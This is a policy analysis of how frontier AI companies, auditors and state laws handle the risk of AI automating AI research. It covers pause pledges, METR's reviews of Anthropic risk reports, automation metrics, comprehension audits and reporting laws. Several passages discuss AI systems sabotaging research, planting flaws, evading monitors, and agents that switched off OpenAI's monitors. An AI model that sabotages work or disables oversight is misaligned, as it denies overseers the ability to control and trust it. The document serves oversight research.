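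Anthropic has clarified this definition twice since February. In April it specified that the models' capabilities must improve twice as fast, and that a doubling of researchers' productivity is not enough. In July it addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools keep it at the old rate, the threshold is not crossed, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without the further acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

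OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" means full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would treat either of two things as evidence of this: a superhuman research-scientist agent, or new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. In May 2026, OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

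Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version set one level for accelerating AI research and another for fully automating a research team. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps critical levels for machine-learning research but puts them in the same chapter as misalignment. That chapter also has a new level for stealth and situational awareness, a model's abilities to avoid detection and to understand its own circumstances. The grouping makes sense because a model that does research unaided is more dangerous if it can also hide what it is doing.

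| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Acceleration: AI has substantially sped up AI progress. Automation: AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost |
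| Test | The trend in overall capability, along with task tests and evidence from staff | Research tasks, including problems from OpenAI's own laboratories | Early-warning tests, followed by a broader assessment |
| Safeguards | Logging and AI analysis of all critical AI development, security research, alignment assessments and reviewed risk reports | High: strong security, and risks sufficiently reduced before release. Critical: no further development until adequate safeguards exist | Stronger security, and a documented case for safety before release or large-scale internal use |
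| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

The same acceleration can cross one company's threshold and fall far short of another's. If a new generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, Anthropic's definition of acceleration would require about the same progress in 10 weeks, but OpenAI's Critical level would require it in four. The doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic would therefore be well below OpenAI's Critical level, although it might qualify as High.

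The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI for not defining "superhuman research-scientist" or specifying which safeguards would be enough at the Critical level. Current models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI could argue either way about whether a model qualifies. The essay points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. It calls for independent bodies to decide when a model crosses the threshold.

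*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April revision, makes a similar criticism. It finds the framework improved overall but calls the new governance section thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

Anthropic has more formal checks, although its executives still have the final say. The executives must share each risk report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose the danger anyway.

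### How pledges to pause became conditional

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required the company to have safeguards in place before deploying a model that had crossed a threshold.

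The rewrite that Anthropic (2026) announced in February separated what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest measures are now only recommendations to the industry, including security strong enough to stop the best-resourced attackers and controls that would bind even the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

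Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the unconditional promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice.

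The remaining commitments depend on competitors. In the table, "highly capable" describes a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic does not list the scenario in the last row, but it follows from what the listed scenarios leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
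| All competitors with highly capable models can show strong evidence of safety | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor cannot show that its models are safe | No required delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider one |

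The industry is now in or near the last of these situations. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and no company scored above a D+ for existential safety in the summer index. The conditions that would require Anthropic to stop are therefore the least likely to occur in a race.

Conditional promises can also leave every company waiting for the others. If three companies each agree to meet a strict standard once the other two do, none has to go first, and all three could keep their promises without changing anything. An unconditional promise avoids this problem but may only let a less careful competitor take the lead. Which kind of promise is worse depends on whether competitors would follow a company that stopped, and no frontier developer has stopped for long enough to test this.

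Critics object that Anthropic's earlier promise did not depend on competitors, and the current policy confirms this by describing the old commitments as applying "without regard to" what other developers did. GovAI worries that other companies will weaken their own frameworks in response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a public exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, lists the abandoned commitments among reasons to doubt that the company will put safety first. Calvin also criticises Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

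Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic raises industry standards by example, and that this works far better from the frontier than from behind it. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological misuse. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were real, but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. Past sacrifices are some evidence of good intentions, but competitors and governments cannot predict from them what Anthropic will do when it crosses the next threshold. A written pledge was supposed to make that clear.

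OpenAI had revised its framework ten months earlier, in April 2025, to take competitors' conduct into account. Before then, it said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new framework it would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised the company for publishing it. The exception makes some sense for release, because withholding a dangerous model protects people less once a similar one is available. It makes less sense for automated research, because a competitor's model does not reduce the chance that OpenAI's own agents will sabotage their successors.

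### Anthropic's February report

Anthropic's threshold is the best documented in practice, because the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and has let METR review two of them. In early February, before the first report, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold in its policy at the time, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

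Later that month, Anthropic published its first risk report. In the section on automated research, the company concluded that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR doubted that the survey was informative and discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took them into account and still found the support inadequate.

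METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but most of it became available only after the model's release. A company deciding whether to use a more dangerous model cannot wait to see whether anything goes wrong.

### The August report and METR's later reviews

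Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be the more powerful of the two, but was not slowing development in general. Keeping a model in-house protects the public from misuse but does little to slow automated research, because the company can still use the model for that research itself.

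In the automated research section of its Risk Report, Anthropic had concluded that the pace had not yet doubled, although its private estimate was just under a twofold increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. She was writing in November about METR's newer data, and the acceleration may have been greater by then than in July.

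Declaring the threshold crossed would have required surprisingly little of Anthropic. The company must obtain a full outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway. The trust can also request an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic's promises about competitors would also have taken effect, but they require no delay in a close race.

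Whether the acceleration was 1.9 or 2.1 therefore mattered less for Anthropic's obligations than for people outside the company. Governments and competitors could have treated a public statement that Anthropic had crossed the threshold as a warning, but they learned only in November that it might have done so by July.

In October, METR had reviewed a different section of the August report, which covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, including systems that could tamper with how a company trains and tests their successors. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also "low". They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards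 or alignment training.

A model that is safe because it cannot carry out a complicated sabotage plan may be followed by a better model that can, and automated research brings better models sooner. If safety depends on monitors catching the attempt, it lasts only as long as the monitors keep up with the models. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

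This was a relatively light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto it. But Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. An outside verdict this critical is worth more than Claude's assessment of the same section, which Anthropic included in its own report.

### The six-week training delay

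Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The company had decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for its next generation of models, and it wanted time to improve both. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues.

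None of Anthropic's written commitments appears to have required the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for slower AI development. The delay is evidence that the company will sometimes stop without being forced to. It also shows the weakness of a voluntary measure, since Anthropic chose how long the delay would last and will judge whether the improvements are good enough.

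The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Better methods could recover part of the lost time. If training efficiency triples every year, six weeks of research improves it by about 13%, so a 90-day run would take about 79 days, recovering 11 of the 42 days lost. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as one estimate mentioned earlier suggests, the saving is about 21 days. Anthropic can also use the chips during the delay to run experiments or improve its existing models. If another company is the first to develop a dangerous capability, a delay at Anthropic may not change when that capability first appears.

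Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are so close together, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. This is compatible with the forecast, because he is describing the disadvantage to Anthropic and the forecasters are estimating the effect on the world. Because its competitors keep going, a company that delays can put itself at a disadvantage and still achieve little.

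The forecast also leaves out how Anthropic uses the time. Six weeks of security work could prevent theft of the model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could matter more than the delay, since those researchers would still be working on safety after January.

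Lifland welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The group doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI helping with the research. On that view, six weeks is too short whatever Anthropic does with it. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, so a short delay with a specific purpose makes more sense to him.

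### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more capable. Unlike the training delay, which happens once, this rule slows the feedback loop each time a new model starts to help build the next.

The wait slows research little at first, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, waiting two weeks for it loses about 2.3 days of progress. If it would make research twice as fast, the wait loses seven days. The rule therefore slows Anthropic most when each new model speeds up research most, which is also when the company will be most tempted to drop the rule.

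Two weeks would let staff or outside testers examine a model before it can influence its successor's training. According to the safety index, OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal use had begun. Because the rule covers only capabilities research, Anthropic could also give its safety researchers the new model first. But the index counted even three weeks of access as a limitation at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and METR expects a full investigation of serious misconduct to take weeks or months.

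## Proposed metrics, reports and audits

When a company judges its own thresholds and chooses its own delays, outsiders have little to check. To notice a dangerous acceleration in time, they would need to know how much of the research AI systems do, how fast the models are improving, and whether people still catch the systems' mistakes. Researchers have proposed ways to measure all three, and have suggested reports, inspectors and audits that would give outsiders access to the results.

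### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes 14 metrics. The table groups them by main use, although several have more than one use, and includes the paper's rating of how sensitive each would be for a company to share.

| Mainly shows | Metric | What the company would record | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | Research tests | AI systems' scores on research tasks | Low |
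| | Team comparisons | Results of AI alone, people alone and both together | Low to moderate |
| | Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds up each kind of task | Low |
| | Use of time | Hours researchers spend on each activity | Low to moderate |
| | Headcount | Number of researchers, and how widely their performance varies | Moderate to high |
| | Use of compute | Shares for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | High |
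| | Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Moderate |
| Pace of progress | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score | Low to moderate |
| Quality of oversight | Staged sabotage | Share of planted misconduct that monitors catch | Low to moderate |
| | Misalignment tests | How often models cheat, deceive or sabotage in tests | Low to moderate |
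| | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | High |
| | Defect reviews | Faults in AI-made work, and when someone found them | Moderate to high |
| | Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Moderate to high |
| | Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high |

Companies already publish many test scores and some survey results, which are among the least sensitive items. Most metrics on oversight of real work are among the more sensitive ones, so if disclosure is voluntary, companies will probably publish more about what AI can do than about whether anyone is checking its work.

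Only compute efficiency measures the pace of progress directly. It tracks how much compute a company needs to match an old result, but it does not show how good the company's best model is or whether AI caused a gain in efficiency. If companies report test scores and surveys separately for safety and capabilities research, comparing the two would show whether safety work is falling behind.

Capital share is easy to calculate:

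capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

A company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $4 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 60%. If it doubles its compute spending and changes nothing else, the share rises to 75%. The share is the same whether the company uses the new chips for thousands of automated researchers or one larger training run, and higher chip prices would raise it too. An overseer therefore also needs a breakdown of how the compute is used, to see whether internal agents are taking a larger part. A company that wanted to look less automated could book its agents' chips as a cost of serving customers, though standard tax definitions of research would make that harder.

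Software would monitor researchers' screens and sort their time into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI systems and reviewing their output. The company would report the mean and median share of time for each category. A shift from writing code to reviewing it would be strong evidence of automation, but scrutiny can fall even if the share of time spent on review stays the same. Someone who spends eight hours a week reviewing 1,000 lines of code has about 29 seconds for each line. If agents produce eight times as much code and review time stays the same, that drops to under four seconds. The software also can't distinguish careful reading from code left open on the screen, and staff may object to the surveillance.

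Subversion incidents are attempts by AI systems, during real work, to sabotage experiments, plant hidden flaws in code or manipulate test results. For each incident, the company would record what the system tried to do, how someone noticed, how severe it was, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Companies would have wide discretion over this last judgement. For example, OpenAI could classify the agents that switched off its monitors in October as subversive or as overzealous. A company can also lower its count by monitoring less, and one that improves its monitoring will find more incidents and appear to be getting worse.

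Companies would collect most of these figures themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company about to raise money might overstate it instead. Outside organisations could run the surveys and collect the data by a standard method, which would also make companies easier to compare.

### When the metrics disagree

Suppose an overseer receives these figures from an imaginary company, covering a month in winter and a month in summer.

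| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 70% | 78% |
| Share of compute used by internal agents | 10% | 25% |
| Yearly gain in compute efficiency | 3-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Time each researcher spends reviewing AI work | 8 hours a week | 8 hours a week |
| AI-written changes for each researcher to review | 10 a week | 30 a week |
| Subversion incidents caught | 12 | 6 |
| Share of staged sabotage caught | 60% | 20% |

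The staged sabotage suggests that the company's monitors caught 60% of attempts in January and only 20% in July. Dividing the detected incidents by those rates gives about 20 real attempts in January (12 / 0.6) and 30 in July (6 / 0.2). The company therefore missed about eight attempts in January and 24 in July, even though it could point out that detected incidents have halved and that progress has barely sped up.

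Individual agents may still be behaving better, since they did three times as much work but made only one and a half times as many attempts. The overseer should worry about the people and monitors around them, because researchers now have 16 minutes for each change instead of 48, and the monitors miss most of what they are meant to catch. The growth in compute for internal agents also suggests that the higher capital share reflects automation, not just larger training runs.

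The overseer should conclude that oversight has weakened but that an intelligence explosion has not begun. Before acting, it should check that the staged sabotage was equally hard to detect both times, because harder tests would lower the detection rate even if the monitors had not changed. If it was, the company should fix its monitoring before giving agents more permissions.

The steady pace is only limited reassurance, because most of the metrics record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues also note that automating the last task holding research back could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measured extent of automation.

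### Reports to governments

The September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions by Chan and colleagues asks policymakers to consider making such reporting compulsory. It says current rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to measure. Companies would report three kinds of information to governments and outside auditors:

- **How likely an explosion is.** This includes how far compute, data, long training runs and hard-to-automate tasks slow research, and how spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Economists lacked these figures when they tried to estimate whether scarce compute would prevent an explosion.
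- **Whether one has begun.** Companies would report the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient.
- **Whether people remain in control.** Companies would describe how they decide to widen internal use of a model, where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, who oversees it, and any incidents.

Companies can reasonably object that these reports would help competitors, since a breakdown of a company's compute could reveal its research strategy. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) observes that Anthropic gave this kind of reason for redacting METR's most useful evidence.

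Confidential reporting would answer much of the objection. The March paper suggests that governments could receive the most sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals protect companies less when few companies report. If there are three, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the average of the other two. With confidential reporting, the public also has to trust the government's reading of the data, as readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR.

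### Where routine development ends

Governments also need to know which signs call for a response. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, launched its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* to try to identify these signs, with a grant of $875,000. In the opening article of the initiative's series, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

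The institute's definition requires an AI system to improve its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and the improved version to then make further improvements. An agent that finds a better training method would meet this definition if the company used the method to build a more capable agent, which then found another. Repairing a crashed training run does not meet it.

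The definition doesn't specify how large a gain is "meaningful" or how much people may contribute before the improvement no longer counts as the system's own. Staff and AI systems at a frontier developer both contribute to many small changes, and none of these might meet the definition on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology itself expects gradual, compounding improvements in models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, rather than one breakthrough. It says there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, and it hopes to develop thresholds for these responses with companies, evaluators and government bodies.

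A Chinese commentary republished in 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) proposes five levels of regulation rather than a single threshold. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra rules. Systems that optimise towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs, and those that form their own hypotheses would need outside tests. Systems that do most of the research would need a licence and continuous audits, and unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement would in principle be banned. The scheme would also stop any one system from proposing, making and judging its own changes. Rules would begin well before full automation, but regulators would still have to decide when a system had reached the next level.

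### Auditors and embedded inspectors

Self-reported figures need checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with secure access to private information verify companies' safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including internal deployment and how the company makes safety decisions. The paper's four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security and social harms such as addiction. They do not include acceleration, so an audit of that risk would need to add the metrics on automation and pace.

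Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors must take on trust. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Fortune (2026) describes it as some outside testing with limited access. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for frontier AI in general. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 in the near term, in which auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and take a broader view of its risks. Bodkin and colleagues add that AAL-2 audits would last for months and include staff interviews. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

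METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came closer to AAL-2 than ordinary pre-release testing does, but METR examined one main question, and Anthropic could refuse its requests for data.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker objection to audits than to public reports. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. An AI company could let only some of the auditors see the most sensitive files, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a redacted report, while the board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full one.

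Independence is harder to secure, because an auditor that depends on a company for fees or continued access has a reason to be lenient, and there are only a few frontier developers to work for. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want alternatives to payment by the audited company, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to examine their proposals carefully, although the proposals include stricter rules for auditors themselves.

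The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. This view is compatible with compulsory audits, since compulsory financial audits do not replace a company's own accounting either.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and assess risks. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. They also want automated monitoring between full audits.

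Inspectors who stay inside the company could respond faster. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent bodies to evaluate AI systems before internal deployment, or place auditors or supervisors inside certain companies. They compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. A resident inspector at Anthropic could have told a regulator in July rather than November that the company's models might have crossed its early-warning threshold.

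These comparisons have limits. Nuclear inspectors apply detailed rules to designs whose physics is well understood, whereas nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does. Banking regulators have met the same difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the 2026 American guidance on how banks should manage their models excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". An embedded inspector could still establish simpler facts, such as when staff began using a new model and whether its monitors were on.

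Close supervision costs money and could slow research, so Chan and colleagues would focus the strictest requirements on companies whose systems are either at the frontier of AI research ability or above a fixed level of it. A frontier rule would always cover the leading companies but would stop covering a company that fell behind, even if its models were still dangerous. A fixed level would keep covering that company, but would also cover more and more smaller developers as they caught up.

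### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues object that none of the 14 metrics has a value at which a company must stop. They propose a comprehension audit instead, which tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. If they don't, nothing that depends on the research can go into use.

Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a new training method or a set of experiments, and study it without telling the team. They then call in the people who directed the work and accepted the results, giving them too little notice to learn what they should already know. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

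Someone on the team must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the reasons for important choices, and someone must at least be familiar with the findings and their analysis. The team does not have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field knows. If three people used hundreds of agents to change a training method, an auditor might ask why they rejected the alternatives and what happens when a chip fails. Different people could answer different questions, but "the agent chose it" would not be a sufficient answer.

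Auditors would give one of three grades. A pass could come with optional advice. A conditional pass, for a gap in a less important area, would set a deadline for fixing it. A failure would pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including release for internal use, until the auditors confirmed that the team had closed the gap. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release systems and force it to withdraw affected ones. Teams could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal. Failing would not count against individuals in performance reviews, which should reduce the temptation to cheat.

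Auditors could test a small random sample. If a fraction p of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n audits is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and a 99% chance requires 90 audits. These probabilities hold only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, the chance in the first case would fall from 99% to about 90%.

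Bodkin and colleagues analysed code changes from open-source AI projects at 224 organisations for evidence that understanding is declining. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code nearly tripled. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The rate would fall by roughly this much if reviewers spread a fixed amount of attention over three times as much code. But comments are an imperfect sign of understanding, because cleaner code needs fewer of them, and open-source projects may not resemble those of frontier developers.

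The audits would not catch everything, since a team could understand its code well and still miss a flaw that an AI system had hidden on purpose. The audits would also take a lot of experts' time, because each auditor needs the skill of a senior researcher and a long introduction to the company's methods. Competition would give companies a reason to weaken the standard, especially if a failed audit delayed an important model.

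Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would make such audits possible, but neither has agreed to test its staff's understanding. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no real-world record, and they propose a pilot in which failures would not restrict development or use. The pilot could show whether auditors agree on grades, but not whether a company would hold back a model because its researchers could not explain it.

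## What the law requires when AI is used inside a company

No law in force in December 2026 clearly requires a company to stop using an unreleased model to build its successor. California requires the largest developers to assess the risks of such use and send summaries to the state, and New York and Illinois will soon require the same. The European Union's rules might require more, but it is unsettled whether they cover a model that a company uses only internally.

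### One case under each set of rules

The table shows what a developer would have to do if it finished training a model, kept it in-house and put thousands of copies to work on the next one. It assumes that the developer earned more than $500 million in the previous year and used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, because the state laws' duties on internal use apply mainly to developers of that size. The Illinois entries follow the engrossed bill, the version before final passage.

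| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the company must assess | What it must report, to whom and when | Whether it must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk from internal use, by its own method | Summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets; critical incidents within 15 days | Only if its own safety framework requires it |
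| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same | Summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on an agreed schedule; critical incidents within 72 hours | As in California, or if it has not registered |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028 | The same, with an outside audit of compliance | Summaries to the state's emergency agency every three months, or on an agreed schedule; critical incidents within 72 hours, also to the attorney general | As in New York |
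| EU AI Act and code of practice | Rules for general-purpose models in force since August 2025; some older models have until August 2027 | If the rules apply: systemic risk throughout the model's life | Safety framework and serious incidents to the EU's AI Office; a detailed report when the model goes on the market | Companies that signed the code must stop if they find the risk unacceptable |
| US executive order | In force, but participation is voluntary | Nothing | Nothing; it may offer the government access 30 days before release | No |

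### The three state laws

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. Under that template, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a report on a new model until it releases the model.

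Separate provisions require the developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". It must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

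Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many staff use the model, how much computing time it takes up or how much the company relies on its work. A company could give a new model to one small research team and call the use limited, even if that team was building the model's successor.

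The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not cover all the dangers of an intelligence explosion in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evaded control. Because faster research is not included, a company whose models had doubled the pace of its research could truthfully report a low catastrophic risk without mentioning the change.

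Nothing the summaries are required to contain would reveal it either. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' disclosures. Companies only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks. Chan and colleagues complain on this basis that existing reporting rules specify no indicators of automation. Quarterly reports could also lag behind events. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research within five months, enough time for only one or two summaries.

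New York could close part of this gap without a new law, because its office has the power to write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. For example, the office could ask for some of the proposed automation metrics.

Each of the three laws makes a company's own framework binding, but none sets a level of risk at which research must stop. If a company breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a fine, which in New York and Illinois can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A promise to pause therefore has legal force as long as it stays in the framework, but the company can remove it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted conditional pledges, which leave a state less to enforce.

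New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but need not include anything about its models. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company of this size.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The audit covers the act's whole section on frameworks and summaries,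 so the auditor will also check the company's reports on internal use.

The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which is easier than showing that its models are safe. If a framework relies on a weak test for sabotage and the company runs it as promised, the auditor could find full compliance. The auditor could still catch a company that skipped the test or misdescribed the result.

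The engrossed Illinois bill sets no separate start date for the duty to send summaries, but the duty to have a framework begins in 2028. During 2027, before audits begin, a company might have to summarise "any assessment" of internal risk even though Illinois law would not yet require it to have a framework for making such assessments. California's law would already require a framework from the same large companies.

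### Incidents inside the company

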